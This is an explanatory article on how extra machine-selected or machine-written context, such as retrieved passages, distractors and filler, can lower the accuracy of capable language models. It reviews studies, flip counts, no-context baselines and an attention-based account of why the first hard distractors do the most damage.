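# When extra machine-generated context makes a capable model's answers worse

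## What extra context is and how its harm is measured

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using everything in its input at each step. Much of that input no longer comes from the person asking. A search program may add passages from a document collection, another program may return the result of a calculation, and a second model may add a summary or a description of a picture. Extra context is text in a model's input, besides the task itself, that another program or model selected or wrote.

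Designers add extra context because a model's own knowledge has gaps and ends with its training, and a good passage can supply what is missing. But a model that answers a question correctly by itself may get it wrong once the text is added. The usual score, a single average over many questions, can hide these errors.

### How the text gets in

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for passages and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) built a typical system in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They converted about 92 million Wikipedia paragraphs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, converted each question in the same way, and gave the model the first five distinct pages that the closest paragraphs came from. People wrote these pages, but a program chose them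 by closeness to the question, which does not guarantee that a page holds the answer. A passage that contains the correct answer is called a gold passage, and any other passage is called a distractor, or a hard distractor if it is on the question's topic.

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their returns before it answers. A tool return is the text a tool sends back, such as search results, the contents of a file or an error message. Each return stays in the input for later steps, so a long job soon fills the available space. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual remedies, which produce more machine-written text. The model summarises its own history and continues from the summary, or it hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and report back in one or two thousand. Captions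 are also machine-written context. One model describes an image in words, and another answers questions with that description in its input.

Guidance files enter the context even earlier. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a kind of README for coding agents that contains setup commands, test instructions and style rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads a similar file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, whether or not the task needs it. Either a person or a model can write these files.

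A program that selects text can pick the wrong page or cut out the wrong part, and one that writes text can also drop or invent a fact. In tests by Ross and colleagues, though, whether a machine had written the text mattered little as long as it still contained the answer. A model that saw the question condensed each page to under 2% of its length and kept the answer in 95% of the gold pages. A program that cut out a 100-word snippet by matching keywords kept it in only 53%. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the condensed pages, 60.7% with the snippets and 81.3% with the full pages.

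### Five kinds of context for one question

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort context into five kinds by how it bears on the question, whatever its route. They illustrate the kinds by having the model complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is", and for each kind they give the change in the logit for "Berlin". A logit is the score a model assigns to a candidate word before it turns all the scores into probabilities. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by about 2.7 against any rival word whose logit has not changed.

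| Kind of context | Text placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden: gives the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual: gives a wrong answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related: about another country's capital | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant: an unrelated sentence | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
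| Random: a word on its own | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

These figures come from one question, so their signs matter more than their sizes. The sentence about France helps even though it does not contain the answer, because it gives an example of the task, which is to name a country and then its capital. The sentence about computers lowers the score without contradicting anything, an effect that depends on how the model's attention works.

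The five kinds of context also don't form a fixed scale from good to bad. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested all but the golden kind on a family of older models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They measured how much the added text raised a model's score for the wrong word that the text contained. False statements affected the largest model much less than the smallest, with a boost of 2.3 compared with 9.7, but random words affected it more, with a boost of 2.0 compared with 0.8.

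### Three ways to be harmed

*Distraction* is the case where useless text draws attention away from the useful. Attention, in the technical sense, is the operation by which a model draws information from earlier words, with weights that sum to one. Many small units in the model, called heads, do this in parallel. A head gives each earlier word $p$ a relevance score $s_p$ and turns the scores into weights:

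$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The attention head then outputs the sum $\sum_p \alpha_p v_p$, where $v_p$ is the information it reads from word $p$. Every added word adds a positive term to the denominator of the weights $\alpha_p$, so if the other scores stay the same, the weight on the question's own words falls. If ten words share a head's attention equally, adding ten more with the same score halves each word's share. Trained heads can give useless words very low scores, so that almost nothing changes. The formula therefore shows only that added text can take weight from the question's words, and we need experiments to measure how much it takes.

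*Misplaced trust* can produce a wrong answer even when the model's attention works properly. The sentence about Munich is directly relevant, and a model that attends to it closely and takes it as true will answer "Munich". The adoption rate is how often a wrong claim placed in an input appears in the model's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the input. It is the better measure of harm because a model that didn't know the answer would probably have been wrong even without the false claim.

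The remaining way is *noise or cost*, where the model has more text to process or works on the wrong things. The extra text can delay the answer. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, the model took about nine seconds to begin answering when it had five full pages to read. Extra text can also lower accuracy, even when it has no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24% lower than on the short versions. Losses persisted when the filler was blank space, and even when the experimenters blocked the model from attending to the filler. The size of the effect varied widely between models. With blank filler, GPT-4o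 lost at most 8.5 points on any task, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on one, and Gemini gained up to 8.6 on grade-school arithmetic.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested newer models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, by putting passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and it wrote 43% less reasoning. On easier problems, a related model reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that answer, much of it checking, was 36% shorter. When its reasoning mentioned the Shakespeare, the model dismissed the text as irrelevant, so confusion about the task is an unlikely explanation. The harm was again uneven. Gemini 3 Flash lost 2.5 points on the same olympiad problems but none on a set of graduate-level science questions.

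One bad search result can cause all three kinds of damage at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because a fix for one may not fix another. For example, shortening the input reduces the noise but doesn't address a single short false sentence.

### The no-context baseline

Here, a model is "capable" at a given task if it can do that task without the extra input. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports a test of 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, which produces fusion by crushing a small fuel capsule. With evidence from two research tools, the mean score of Gemma 4, a smaller open model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one tool and 49.4 with the other. GPT-5.4's mean score rose from 63.2 to only 63.9 and 64.5. The evidence filled a gap in Gemma 4 that GPT-5.4 mostly did not have. When a model has so little to gain, even modest harm can make the extra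 input not worth including.

Measuring whether extra context harms a model requires a no-context baseline, which is the same model's result on the same task without that context. Many experiments omit it and compare clean input with corrupted input. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) criticise this as the wrong comparison for judging whether a tool is worth using. In an invented example, a model scores 90% with clean search results and 70% with corrupted ones, so corruption lowers its score by 20 points. The corrupted results are still better than none if the model scores 60% without search, but worse than none if it scores 80%. The 20-point gap is the same in both cases, so the baseline is needed to distinguish them.

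The baseline should also differ from the other conditions only in the missing text, which is hard to achieve. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed its model to answer only from the passages supplied. That instruction makes no sense without passages, so it had to be changed for the baseline, which the paper concedes "is not a strictly matched condition". Some of any difference between the baseline and the other conditions may therefore come from the wording of the instruction. Zhang, Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the agent's prompt, tools and step limit the same and withholding only the evidence. In their test, agents that persistently received false evidence did worse than agents that received none. However, an agent whose searches all return nothing may do worse than the same model asked the question directly, and the direct question is the fairer comparison for someone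 deciding whether to use an agent at all.

### Helpful and harmful flips

A difference between two averages doesn't show which answers changed. A harmful flip is a case the model answers correctly without the extra context and wrongly with it, and a helpful flip is the reverse. The change in the number of correct answers is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without extra context. Adding the context corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 80 right ones. The score rises to 80 + 8 − 6 = 82, so the context looks helpful on average, even though the model now gets wrong 7.5% of the questions it had right. That trade is worthwhile in a quiz, but it may not be if the 6 are routine cases on which someone had learned to rely.

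Real experiments have the same structure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) divides questions this way, using GPT-3's answers with and without one retrieved paragraph.

| | Right both ways | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Wrong both ways | Score alone → with context | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 74% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 80% → 82% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3, one paragraph | 24% | 17% | 10% | 49% | 34% → 41% | 29% |
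| Qwen 3.5 9B, five pages | 36% | 45% | 4% | 15% | 40% → 81% | 9% |

GPT-3 gained seven points overall but got more than a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The search caused most of this harm. The paragraph it retrieved contained the answer for 88% of the helpful flips, where a wrong answer became right, but only 14% of the harmful ones, where a right answer became wrong. The Qwen figures from Ross and colleagues look far better, but every set of pages in that experiment included a gold page, which a program had substituted in for 39% of the questions. An ordinary search would have missed some of those pages. Even with a gold page in the input, 88 of 2,391 answers went from right to wrong. Condensing the pages reduced the harmful flips from 88 to 78, but it also reduced the helpful ones from 1,076 to 1,052, so the total number of correct answers was slightly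 lower.

### Flips that happen by chance

Many models generate text partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently when asked again. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and is asked it twice with identical input, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If someone had added a passage before the second attempt, this change would have looked like a harmful flip.

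Small samples also mislead. Ross and colleagues compare versions of the retrieved pages with McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that flipped and checks whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. In the invented example, the 14 flips split 8 to 6. Fourteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about four times in five, so the rise from 80 to 82 would be no evidence that the context helps.

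To account for randomness in a model's answers, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked each exam question 20 times with 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of it and 20 times without. For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. They then averaged the sizes of these changes, ignoring their direction so that gains and losses could not cancel. Chance alone makes this average greater than zero. To find out by how much, they repeated the calculation using only the no-context answers, treating some of them as if they had come with context. They subtracted this result, called the noise floor, from the original average.

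The remaining harm was substantial. On a hard multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its overall score moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four tests, and its worst-affected tenth lost between 4 and 12 points. Both models ran with reasoning switched off. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning removed much of the effect, but not all of it. The questions most affected also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on the multiple-choice exam. A list of fragile questions for one model therefore doesn't predict which questions will be fragile for another, so anyone who changes models has to measure again.

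## Retrieved passages on the right topic that lack the answer

A search program ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so the passages it retrieves tend to be on topic even when they lack the answer. Someone who asks which film features a certain Willie Nelson song may get a page about Nelson's career that never names the film. Such a page is a hard distractor because it contains names, dates and titles of the right kind, and the model has to recognize that none of them answers the question.

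### A score for distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the label "irrelevant" with a number. They gave a model one question and one passage that lacked the answer, and instructed it to answer from the passage or, if the passage held no answer, to write NO-RESPONSE. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, the distracting effect is

$$DE_q(d) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, d)$$

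A score of 0.9 means the model abstains only one time in ten. Computing the score takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the abstaining reply, not a written answer. A separate model first removed every passage that stated or implied the correct answer.

Some of the passages came from a search of Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others, in four styles.

| Type of written passage | Example, paraphrased |
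|---|---|
| Related topic: close to the question, no answer | Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son |
| Hypothetical: a different answer for a different situation | Asked for the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, it describes ancient Roman couples going on a week's hunting trip |
| Negation: a wrong answer, denied | It is a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings |
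| Modal: a wrong answer, stated as uncertain | The pyramids may owe their construction to a sloping embankment that wound around them |

Of the four types, modal passages were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. Ordinary search, with a second model reordering the results, produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method did, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one.

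Related-topic passages scored low, which suggests that being on topic is not enough to mislead a model. Modal and negated passages also name a candidate answer. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". Amiraz and colleagues gave Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, the gold passage, which named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a second passage that called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the second passage instead described films that used other Willie Nelson songs.

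The misconception passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. Across many passages, the ranking from least to most distracting was largely the same for each model, and the paper concludes that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. The size of the effect can still differ greatly between models, and this passage hardly affected the largest one.

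A high score can also occur when the model's answer is right, because a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory is counted as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that a habit of answering from memory would raise all their scores alike.

### Better search leaves harder distractors

The average distracting effect of irrelevant passages fell steadily from the top of the search results down. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads each of the top results together with the question and reorders them. Reranking raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions, probably because a passage that looks like an answer to two ranking programs will often look like one to the model that reads it.

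These averages cover only the irrelevant passages. A reranker also moves gold passages up, so a system with one may well answer more questions correctly overall. But the irrelevant passages that a better search still returns are, on average, more misleading than those a weaker search returns.

### When the answer is also in the input

A retrieved set often contains both a gold passage and some distractors. Amiraz and colleagues tested this case on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Given only the gold passage, the models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of questions correctly. Adding a weak distractor (score below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding a hard one (score above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost the least, and the three smallest models each lost more than 11 points.

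That experiment compares two kinds of input without a no-context baseline, so it can't measure harmful flips. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured them in *MisleadQA*. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a year, a place or a particular entity. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the distractor would give the true figure for 2016. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters first answered without context. On the questions they got right, adding only the distractor made them switch to the distractor's answer 29.3% of the time. When the gold passage was also included, that rate fell to 0.9%.

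The 0.9% looks much milder than the losses of 6 to 11 points, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both from memory and from the gold passage, and their distractors stated plainly which year or place they described. Amiraz and colleagues chose distractors for their high scores and included questions the model may not have known. A model that knows the answer and has a clear passage confirming it is probably hard to mislead with a true statement about something else. Without the gold passage, models were sometimes misled even when they recognised the mismatch. In a separate check, they classified only 62.4% of the distractors as not applying to the question, and they still chose the answer from a correctly classified distractor 20.3% of the time.

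Training can reduce the damage. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, using either ordinary search results or the most distracting passages they could find. Half of the examples in the second, "hard" set had no passage containing the answer. On one set of test questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% after hard training, 7.6 points above its 42.1% after ordinary training (the paper's summary gives 7.5%). Most of the gain came when no passage contained the answer, which suggests that the model had learned to answer from its own knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model gained at most 2.6 points over the best alternative training, and lost 0.8 on one set. When a passage did contain the answer, hard training sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 3.9 points, perhaps because the model had learned to discount some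 good passages too.

### The first drop of ink

Research tools and agents may gather hundreds of passages, rather than one gold passage and one distractor, and the proportion of hard distractors among them is unknown. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied that proportion while keeping the input length fixed.

Each input held a gold passage and enough distractors of 100 to 150 tokens to reach a set length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, ranked high for the question. GPT-4o-mini removed any that stated the answer, even in different words. The remaining distractors were either random Wikipedia passages or filler that repeated simple sentences about green grass and a blue sky. The experimenters shuffled the passages and ran 200 questions from each of four question sets at every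 setting. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, with filler as the remaining distractors.

| Question set | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Part of the total loss within the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.5% | 68% |
| PopQA | 92.0% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 79% |
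| HotpotQA | 70.0% | 60.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | all of it |

If every hard distractor did equal damage, every value in the last column would be 10%. The paper's text reports the 58% for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, but that model's accuracies on Natural Questions (68.0%, 45.5% and 32.5%) give 63%. With either figure, most of the damage came early. The experimenters found the same pattern in most of the settings they tried, including with an 80-billion-parameter model.

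The harmful number of distractors was larger than the effect's name suggests. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about a thousand passages of this size, so 10% is about a hundred hard distractors, far more than the five pages that a typical RAG system supplies. With 1%, or about ten distractors, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 0 and 3.5 points on three of the question sets, but ten points on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts.

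The steep early fall also depends on input length. On Natural Questions with inputs of 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% at 10% and 82.5% at 100%. At 16,000 tokens, its score fell by 14.5 points in total, 2.0 of them in the first 10%, so the decline was close to linear. With 200 questions per setting, chance can move each of these scores by two or three points.

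### Why the first few distractors take the most attention

Gao and colleagues derive the early fall from the attention formula. Let $p$ stand for the share of distractor text that is hard. Suppose that the gold passage has $T_g$ tokens, each with relevance score $s$. There are $T_d$ tokens of distractors. The hard ones score lower than the gold passage by $\Delta_h$, and the easy ones by a larger amount $\Delta_e$. The question and instructions add $T_o$ tokens, which score lower by $\Delta_o$. The attention on the gold passage is its part of the whole sum:

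$$A(p) = \frac{T_g e^{s}}{T_g e^{s} + (1-p)\,T_d e^{s-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d e^{s-\Delta_h} + T_o e^{s-\Delta_o}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T_g e^{s}$ gives

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}$$

where

$$a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \qquad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}, \qquad c = \frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the distractors if all were easy, $b$ is their pull if all were hard, and $c$ is the pull of everything else. Because hard distractors have scores closer to the gold passage's, $b$ is larger than $a$. The denominator therefore rises linearly with $p$. Attention is one divided by the denominator, so it drops quickly while the denominator is small and then levels off.

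In a very large context, $a$ can be so big that the 1 and the $c$ hardly matter. The attention that remains, as a fraction of what the gold passage had with no hard distractors, is then

$$\frac{A(p)}{A(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1 + p\left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)}, \qquad \frac{b}{a} = e^{\Delta_e - \Delta_h}$$

If the gap $\Delta_e - \Delta_h$ is 4, $b/a$ is $e^4$, or about 55, so each hard token gets as much attention as 55 easy ones. At $p$ = 10%, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.1 × 54), or about 16%. At $p$ = 100%, it is 1/55, or about 2%. The next table shows the formula's values next to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

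| Hard share of the distractors | Attention left on the gold passage (formula, gap of 4) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 65% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 27% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 16% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 4% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 2% | 62.0% |

Both columns fall fast and then flatten, but attention and accuracy are different measures. Under the formula, attention falls by 98%, while the model keeps 71% of its original score. The experiment did not test the model without context, so some of the remaining correct answers may come from memory.

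To check the assumption behind the formula, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the small set of Llama-3.1-8B heads mainly responsible for finding relevant text. Easy distractors scored 7 to 10 below the gold passage, and hard ones only 2 to 3 below. The gap between hard and easy distractors averaged 5.83, which means one hard token draws as much attention as about 340 easy ones. The gap was widest, at 8.0, when only 1% of the distractors were hard, and narrowed to 4.1 when 90% were. The first hard distractors therefore draw even more attention than a constant gap implies.

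The paper leaves $T_g$ out of its definitions of $a$ and $b$, which makes both too large by a factor equal to the length of the gold passage, 100 or more. This doesn't affect their ratio, but it makes the shortcut for very large contexts doubtful. With a thousand passages and easy distractors that score 8 below the gold passage, $a$ is only about 0.3, so the 1 in the denominator matters. If hard distractors score 2.5 below, the full formula without $c$ leaves 14% of the attention at $p$ = 10%, so the conclusion still holds. The formula also gives every token of one kind the same score, although in a real passage a few words with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

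A remedy based on the theory failed in Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing all the attention scores by 0.9 widens the differences between them, which should favour the gold passage, but it lowered accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors, probably because the model was trained with the original scores.

### Why filtering recovered so little

If distractors cause the harm, removing them should reverse it, but removing passages also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues designed a test to separate the two effects. In one series, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80% from hard distractors and the rest from random passages, and removed hard distractors in steps until 27,000 tokens remained. In the other, they started with 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages, and removed random passages at the same pace.

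Accuracy rose almost equally in both series as the input shrank from 131,000 tokens to 47,000. By then the first series had lost about four-fifths of its hard distractors, but it showed no visible advantage over the second, which removed random text. It did better only in the last step, when its share of hard distractors fell from 44% to 3%. In a further test, the experimenters shortened the input while keeping that share fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped.

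The attention formula explains part of this. At a fixed length and with a gap of 4, cutting the hard share from 80% to 44% raises the gold passage's attention only from about 2% to 4% of its original level. Attention rises steeply only when the hard share is near zero, so a filter that catches most of the hard distractors can leave a model's performance almost unchanged.

The formula doesn't easily explain why removing random passages helped so much. All the hard distractors, about 26,000 tokens, stayed in the input throughout the second series. If these took most of the attention, removing the random text should have freed very little. Either random passages draw more attention than the grass-and-sky filler did, or a shorter input helps in some way other than increasing attention to the gold passage.

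The paper recommends keeping hard distractors out during search instead of filtering them afterwards. The reranking results make that advice harder to follow, because a more precise search lets through fewer distractors, but those that remain are more misleading.

### Length, number of documents and competition

Adding passages to an input makes it longer, increases the number of separate documents, and adds text that competes with the gold passage. Several experiments have tried to change one of these at a time.

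Du and colleagues argue that length alone does harm, based on tests with blank space and with filler hidden from the model's attention. Distance between the facts and the question was not the whole explanation. When they put the blank space before the facts, so that the facts stayed next to the question, the performance of two small open models still fell by up to 17% and 20% at 30,000 tokens.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hidden filler is not a fair test of length. Hiding words without renumbering the others leaves a long gap in the positions, which does not occur in training. Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in the input and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral text in view, but about 50% of the time when the same text was hidden.

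Blank space was also a poor substitute for harmless text. On a multiple-choice exam, the same model scored 59.1% with nothing added, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much blank space. These results weaken two of the tests by Du and colleagues, but not their experiments with ordinary essays as filler, which also lowered accuracy. Looking up a code is easier than solving a problem, and Liu allows that length may still hurt reasoning. Newer models did worse on mathematics problems when Shakespeare's text came first, which also suggests that length can hurt reasoning.

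Liu's evidence for competition is weaker than it looks because it mainly tests contradiction, which is a more severe problem than an ordinary on-topic passage that lacks the answer. When statements of the same form replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%, but nearly all of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the input showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. Statements about the codes of other objects are closer to an ordinary on-topic passage, and they made almost no difference in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. This fits the Nelson song example, where films for other songs did no harm but a rival film for the same song did.

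Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested semantic competition using natural passages. Each input held 20 snippets of 50 words, and only one contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In the control version, 15 of the 19 came from far down the ranking. The two versions were nearly the same length.

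Phi-2, a small open model, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions with only the gold snippet, 24.5% with the hard set and 30.5% with the control set. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, but the 4.5-point difference between its hard and control sets could be due to chance. On a looser measure, which counts any reply that contains the answer, Phi-2 scored 7 points higher with the control set than with the hard set, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9 points higher.

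Competition therefore does harm even when length is fixed, but the swap restored only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss. The control set still held four hard snippets, or 21% of its distractors, and judging by the ink experiments, these would limit the recovery. Some of the remaining loss could come from having 20 snippets instead of one. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's recovery in exact answers disappeared, so the size of the effect depends on how a system splits its documents.

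The number of documents can affect answers even when the total length stays the same, at least for some models. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) used questions that need facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed distracting paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from their own articles, which kept the total length and the position of the facts about the same. Cutting 20 documents to the few essential ones improved most models' scores by 5% to 10% on one question set, and cutting ten to two improved them by 10% to 20% on another. Qwen2.5 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents.

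This design slightly changes the content as well as the number of documents. It replaces paragraphs from other articles with more text from the articles that hold the answer, and that text may distract the model less. When Levy and colleagues used random paragraphs as the distractors, larger models did better with more documents on one question set and much worse on the other, so adding a document does not have a fixed effect on accuracy.

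### Results on newer models

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with at most 80 billion parameters, and many from models with fewer than 10 billion. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) ran a matched test on newer commercial models, using 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. Each question came with its source document alone, with that document plus two or four others on the same topic, or with that document plus two or four unrelated ones of similar length.

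| Model | Source only | Two on-topic | Two unrelated | Four on-topic | Four unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini did worse with on-topic documents than with unrelated ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. Taken together, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's scores stayed within about two points of each other, a difference of at most six questions. Grok lost about six points with four on-topic documents, but with two it did slightly better than with unrelated ones. The on-topic sets were also 6% to 11% longer in characters, which may account for part of the gap.

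These losses are much smaller than those of the older models, even though the typical input with four distractors was more than 120 pages long. The comparison is rough, because adding two to four whole documents is different from adding hundreds of short passages. The distractors also came from a search for similar documents, whereas Amiraz and colleagues chose theirs for how strongly they mislead models. A model that handles the first kind well may still fail on the second.

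Stronger models with live search still make errors after retrieval. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reviews wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high reasoning effort. Of GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved an error after retrieval and 27.8% an error before or during it, with some involving both. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. An error after retrieval can come from following a distractor or from reasoning badly about a good page, so distraction accounts for only part of these failures.

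## What an irrelevant sentence does inside a model

A sentence about computers placed before a question about Germany can lower the score a model gives the right answer, even though nothing in the sentence could pass for an answer. This differs from a hard distractor, which resembles an answer and competes with the gold passage for attention.

### Early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and added a sentence to each that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. Working step by step, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems but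 only 72.4% of the altered ones. Each problem was tested with different added sentences, and the model solved every altered version for only 6% of the problems. It was correct 63.1% of the time when the added sentence was on the problem's topic, and 80.7% when it was off topic, such as a sentence about someone's shoe size.

How the problems were chosen may explain part of the drop. The experimenters kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, while the model solved about 60% of a wider set. Some of its successes probably depended on the exact wording, so even a harmless change would have made it fail a few. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

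A year later, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the opposite. On-topic passages without the answer lowered accuracy, but random Wikipedia passages raised it by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this gain, then changed the settings. The original test had used small, heavily compressed models, asked for answers of at most five tokens and cut off every reply at 15. It had also given chat models plain text without their usual formatting. With more room to answer and normal formatting, scores without the random passages improved, and the benefit of adding them shrank or disappeared. Cut-off and malformed replies had caused many of the original errors, so the random text may have changed the form of the answers more than the models' ability to find them.

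### How much the right answer loses

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues tried to trace the harm from irrelevant text through a model's internal steps. In their example, the sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the logit, or raw score, for "Berlin" by 1.1.

Copying words from the input can make "Berlin" a less likely next word, but it can't explain why the logit for "Berlin" falls. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models raise the logit of any word that has already appeared in the input, even a random one, and named this effect contextual entrainment. When the model turns logits into probabilities, a higher logit for "Computers" lowers the probability of "Berlin", because the probabilities sum to one. This step doesn't change the logit for "Berlin".

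The next table gives average changes over many factual questions. The lead is the gap between the right answer's logit and its closest rival's.

| Model | Short unrelated statement: score | Short unrelated statement: lead | Paragraph of about 100 tokens: score | Paragraph of about 100 tokens: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
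| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

If every logit fell by the same amount, the probabilities would not change. In Llama, a short statement lowered the closest rival's logit by most of the amount it lowered the right answer's, so the right answer kept most of its lead. Qwen did slightly better. The longer paragraphs reduced the lead in all five models, and in most of them by much more than the short statement did.

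### From the prefix to the prediction

Part of each layer processes one word position at a time. At the position of a name like "Germany", it adds associated information, such as facts about the country. Kukreja and colleagues found that these additions were practically the same with and without the irrelevant sentence, or prefix, so the prefix did not appear to disrupt what the model retrieves about Germany. The model also added information associated with the irrelevant words, so it held information about both topics.

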